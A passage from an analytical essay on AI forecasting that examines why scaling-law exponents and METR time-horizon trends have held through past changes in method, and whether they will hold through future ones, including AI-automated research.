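So far the gain looks larger than that. METR puts the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at about an hour. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the best models would have reached about eight hours by November 2026. A horizon of 40 hours is 2.3 doublings higher, which puts models about 16 months ahead of the old trend, and the lead was still growing. If measurement error inflated the 40-hour estimate by the full factor of 2.3, the lead would be about eight months, so the predicted size of the gain could still be right. The continued fast growth is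 harder to reconcile with the prediction that the gain would be almost complete in 2025.

The mechanism may still be real. METR thinks AI automation of research is now probably the main reason for the faster pace at Anthropic, but on Cotra's reading of its report, several causes may have contributed at the start. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) attributes part of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning having made progress easier.

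Reinforcement learning's contribution could therefore have faded roughly as predicted while automation replaced it, leaving the overall trend almost unchanged. The early 2026 forecast had included this possibility as a reason progress might speed up instead of slowing down. Telling the two causes apart would require knowing how much compute each developer has used for reinforcement learning since 2024, which few of them publish.

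## Why some regularities carry over, and whether the reasons apply to future transitions

A forecast for 2028 has to cover methods that nobody has measured yet. Whether an old regularity is a reasonable guide to them depends on why it held through earlier changes. The four main explanations have different implications for the next transition.

### The data determine the exponent

If the scaling exponent comes from the data and not from the network, a new architecture should not change it. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) gives a geometric argument for this, which *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) develops. Suppose the examples vary in only d independent directions. Halving the distance between a new example and the nearest known one then takes 2^d times as many examples, which leads to an exponent of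 about 4/d. This matched experiments on artificial data with a known d. The match was less clear for ordinary image collections, and the width of the network also changed the exponent. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that models learn separate skills in order of how often they are useful. If the k-th skill is useful with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), a model with the first n skills has a reducible loss proportional to n^−α. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, α is also the exponent for model size.

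The skills argument also links the two exponents in the loss equation. If a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn each skill, the data exponent should be α/(α + 1), where α is the size exponent, so the data exponent should always be smaller. The corrected Hoffmann fit has a size exponent of 0.348, which implies a data exponent of 0.258. The fitted data exponent is 0.366, which is larger than the size exponent and contradicts the simplest version of the theory.

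*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent from two properties of a text collection. The exponent γ describes how fast the next token becomes more predictable as more of the preceding text is known, and β describes how fast the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. With P training tokens, random noise in the measured links shrinks as 1/√P, so a model can detect links up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)). Reducible loss then falls with an exponent of γ/(2β), which is 0.185 for a collection of simple stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. Loss curves for two transformer designs closely matched these exponents. The tests covered links over a few tens of tokens, far fewer than current models process at once.

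Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep architectures share this exponent and differ only in their constants, while shallow networks do worse. The shared data exponents that Hestness and Bansal found are consistent with this. Architecture can still affect exponents, however. LSTMs and transformers had different compute exponents on the same text, and the data exponent rose with the number of experts in sparse models trained on one dataset. *Algorithmic progress in language models* instead found evidence of stable exponents, which barely changed when its regression let them vary over time. But its models come from many laboratories with different data and tuning, so the controlled experiments deserve more weight.

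A weaker version fits better, in which the data limit how steep the slope can be and an architecture reaches that limit only if it can use the structure in the data. The old LSTM may have fallen short of the limit, while the xLSTM and the transformer had similar slopes. This is an inference from separate experiments.

A scaling law can arise without power laws in the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers on random walks through a random network of about 8,000 points. Neither the walks nor the network contained a power law, but the loss still followed a power law. When they trained on increasingly simplified versions of natural language, the exponent for model size changed steadily, while the exponent for dataset size stayed near 0.5.

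Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents come mainly from features that current language models share, such as softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. Their theory gives an exponent of 1/3 for data, 1/3 for model size and 1/6 for compute, whatever the details of the text. The corrected Hoffmann values of 0.366, 0.348 and 0.178 are close to these. Liu and Gore also expect sparse models to keep the same exponents and change only the constants. The joint law of Ludziejewski and colleagues supports this for compute, because that exponent hardly moved, but not for size and data, whose exponents moved in opposite directions.

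The two views differ on which future changes are risky for a forecaster. If the data determine the exponents, new kinds of training data could change them, including the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) finds that the frequencies of board positions in AlphaZero's games also follow a power law, which is some reassurance. If Liu and Gore are right, new data would mostly change the constants, and the risk comes from replacing basic parts of the network.

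### The law leaves out how the compute is used

Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, explains persistence by what the compute law omits. The law relates loss to an amount of compute and contains nothing about chips, number formats or which experts a token uses. Lu proposes reading its compute variable as "logical compute", the work that a plain dense version of the model would need. Engineers then look for cheaper ways to get the same result:

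energy used = logical compute / efficiency

A better chip or a sparse architecture raises efficiency without changing the relation between loss and logical compute. Under the joint law for sparse models, for example, a dense model needs about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP to match the loss of an eight-expert model trained with 10^21. In Lu's terms, the sparse run used 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP of logical compute, and the dense law correctly predicts its loss from that figure.

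This account also explains how progress can continue along a flattening curve. Lu considers a case with a compute exponent of 0.063 and a constant yearly supply of energy. Under Lu's formula, ten years of accumulated compute reduce the reducible loss by about 14 percent if efficiency never improves, and by about 25 percent if it doubles every two years.

Because the law leaves out the method, it cannot predict how efficient the next method will be. A forecaster with only the dense law could not have calculated the factor of 1.8. The account is also hard to refute, because any model that beats the old law can count as more efficient. To test it, researchers would need to measure a new method's efficiency at one scale and check whether the same factor holds at others.

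Sparse models come fairly close to passing this test, since their gain rises by only 8 or 9 percent with each tenfold increase in compute. The change from LSTMs to transformers fails it, because the gain more than doubled over the same interval. Lu's paper has no experiments of its own. Its equation predicts loss, so it does not explain why pass rates after reinforcement learning should follow any particular curve.

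### New methods take over as old ones level off

A trend in capability can stay smooth even if every method behind it eventually stops helping. Suppose a new method arrives every two years, and each one raises the time horizon eightfold over two years and then adds nothing. The horizon then doubles every eight months for as long as new methods arrive. A plot of past results would not show that the supply of methods was about to run out.

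Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) formalize this idea in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They treat capability as the product of several S-shaped curves that start rising at different times, such as one for base models and one for reasoning. They prove that the product first grows exponentially, then more slowly as the curves level off, and stops growing after the last one does. On this account, expecting METR's exponential trend to continue is partly a bet that breakthroughs will keep coming.

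Ge and colleagues also fitted a single S-curve to METR's early data and found that its midpoint had already passed, on 6 June 2025. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, and OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes that spring, so the ceiling would have been roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper appeared. The S-curve had fitted the past data far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, but that measure compares horizons on a linear scale, where the errors for a few recent models outweigh those for all the others. Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one.

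Their two-part model has held up better so far. It puts the midpoint for base models in November 2024 and the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026. METR's November 2026 results show no plateau, but five months after the second midpoint is too soon to rule out a slowdown. If growth continues, newer methods may have taken over from reasoning, as the theory requires for a long exponential trend.

Growing spending also contributes to the smoothness. Compute for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which alone makes a method with a steeper slope look better every year. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress is less smooth than the usual trend lines suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. This explanation therefore supports extending a capability trend only if spending keeps rising and new methods keep arriving.

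### Developers select the methods that scale

Developers adopted the transformer partly because it kept improving as they made it larger. In the comparison by Tay and colleagues, several other designs did as well or better at small sizes but fell behind at larger ones. As it grew, ALBERT, which reuses the same parameters in every layer, dropped from 62 to 54 on the SuperGLUE language tests.

A trend drawn through leading models leaves out designs that scaled poorly. Among the architectures that developers adopted, slopes stayed the same or improved. This suggests that developers found a few designs that scale well among the many they tried, not that neural networks in general scale well.

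Forecasters may also select which regularities they use, keeping the trends that have held so far and forgetting the rest. There is less evidence for this. Two of the best-known failures, Kaplan's rule for splitting compute and Clark's cutoff for sparse models, are well documented because other researchers corrected them. If other patterns failed and nobody wrote about them, those cases cannot be counted.

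Developers kept the architectures that scaled well, so the past record is weak evidence about an arbitrary new one. It is better evidence about the best future models, because developers will select again and have little reason to replace a method that scales well with one that scales worse. This is an inference from how developers choose, and it applies only to performance at the scale they can afford, which is what they select for. They do not try to preserve the best ratio of tokens to parameters or the shape of a reinforcement learning curve, so those can change even when the overall trend continues. Selection can also miss good methods, since a laboratory that screens ideas in small tests would discard one that helps only at large scale.

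### The argument that a new paradigm would continue the trend

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* disputes some people's argument that human-level AI is far off because language models cannot reach it and a new paradigm must come first. It argues that the conclusion would not follow even if the premise were true. It estimates the wait using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the remaining wait will be about as long as the time already passed. In the usual formula, after t years without an event, the chance of waiting at least another x years is t/(t + x).

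| Size of the next breakthrough | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as the transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| As large as modern deep learning | 16 | about 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

The essay focuses on the left side of this table and argues that a one-in-four chance of the necessary breakthrough within three to five years is too high to treat the risk as remote. It considers the estimates cautious because the number of researchers is growing and AI systems will increasingly help them.

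The essay's second argument, which bears more directly on trends, is that if the current paradigm stalled, progress would resume after a few months of confusion, where language models left off and at about the same rate. Laboratories have little reason to gamble on a new paradigm while extra compute still improves results under the current one. If that stops, they will already have the chips, the money and a stock of untested proposals. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but most of that time went into scaling up, which would not have to happen again.

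In its strongest form, this argument does not depend on any scaling law surviving. The new method could follow a scaling law with a different equation, exponent and constants, and the capability trend could still continue because the same laboratories would be spending similar sums on the same goal. Reasoning models are the best example, because researchers needed new equations for reinforcement learning but time horizons kept growing exponentially.

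The main weakness is that this history contains only three transitions, and only the last took place while anyone was tracking time horizons as new models came out. The essay's list of landmarks also includes a 43-year gap between the multilayer perceptron in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Researchers had proposals during those decades too, but for most of that time they lacked the hardware and data to show which ones worked. Today's laboratories have far more of both, which makes another gap that long less likely but does not guarantee that a good candidate already exists.

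The claim about the rate also does not match what happened. Time horizons had doubled about every 196 days on the long-run trend and now double about every 110 days. The change from LSTMs to transformers steepened the slope of loss against compute. In both cases, a forecaster who assumed the old rate would have predicted too little progress. The next change could also bring a better exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues note that convolutional networks learn some simple artificial languages from less data than transformers do, and suggest that an undiscovered class of architectures might likewise learn real language from less data. Progress could also slow if the current method stops working and laboratories have to accept one that scales less well.

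Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, give a reason to expect a longer wait for the next paradigm. They analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. Research attention began to concentrate on fewer topics in 2017, the year of the transformer, after decades with little change. More than half of researchers' moves between subfields were into AI. The number of ideas in active use rose after each breakthrough and later fell, modestly after the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 and severely after the transformer. If new paradigms combine ideas from outside the current one, a field that concentrates on the current paradigm may have fewer ideas to combine.

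This challenges the essay's assumption that more researchers will keep breakthroughs coming at a steady pace. But Lu and colleagues count each noun that recurs in abstracts as an idea, which is a rough measure, and they consider the period since 2022 too short for a firm conclusion. Their data also leave out unpublished work inside companies. Reasoning models arrived seven years into the period of narrowing attention, which suggests narrow attention does not prevent large changes in method.

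### If AI systems design the next methods

METR found that AI is probably responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so this is more than a distant possibility. No source measures how such acceleration would affect the time between transitions, so any estimate is an inference. Outsiders have needed roughly a year to publish a first law for a new method and about two more to test or correct it. If changes as large as reasoning models came every 18 months, outside forecasters would have a first law for only a few months before the next method arrived, too short a time to test it well.

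Researchers disagree about how likely such a pace is. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), John Schulman of Thinking Machines says that new models repeatedly seem astonishing, then show their weak points within a month or so. Those weak points limit the whole research process, so research does not become a hundred times faster when a model writes far more code than a person does. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten thinks the main question is how far the present recipe of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner a chip could run. If the distance is small, AI researchers would soon run out of large improvements to find. If it is large, they could produce several more transitions, each with its own constants to measure.

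Automation could also speed up the measuring. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SLDBench v2*, tested eight AI agents on 30 scaling problems that a standard power law fits poorly. The agents had to find an equation from smaller training runs and predict the results of larger ones. When they received all the data for the smaller runs at once, their median R² was between 0.72 and 0.75, compared with 0.455 for the standard power law (0 is no better than guessing the average). The agents had up to one hour per attempt, so at least the fitting step no longer needs to take researchers months.

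The agents did much worse when they had to choose which experiments to pay for. Their median R² fell to between 0.24 and 0.57, and the share of attempts that did no better than the average or gave no usable answer rose from 11 to 32 percent. Agents that bought every experiment did about as well as those that had received all the data, so the worse results came from the choice of experiments. The agents preferred cheap experiments, which often left out the conditions that mattered at larger scale. Still, the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, typically spent only 4 percent of the cost of the full set.

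These tests replayed recorded results, so they do not show how well agents would run new training experiments. The preference for cheap runs is still a concern, because small models distorted Kaplan's rule for splitting compute. If a method's advantage appears only at large scale, even a perfect planner needs some large runs. Automation would then speed up re-measurement mainly for organisations that can afford those runs, and outside forecasters would benefit only if the organisations published the results.
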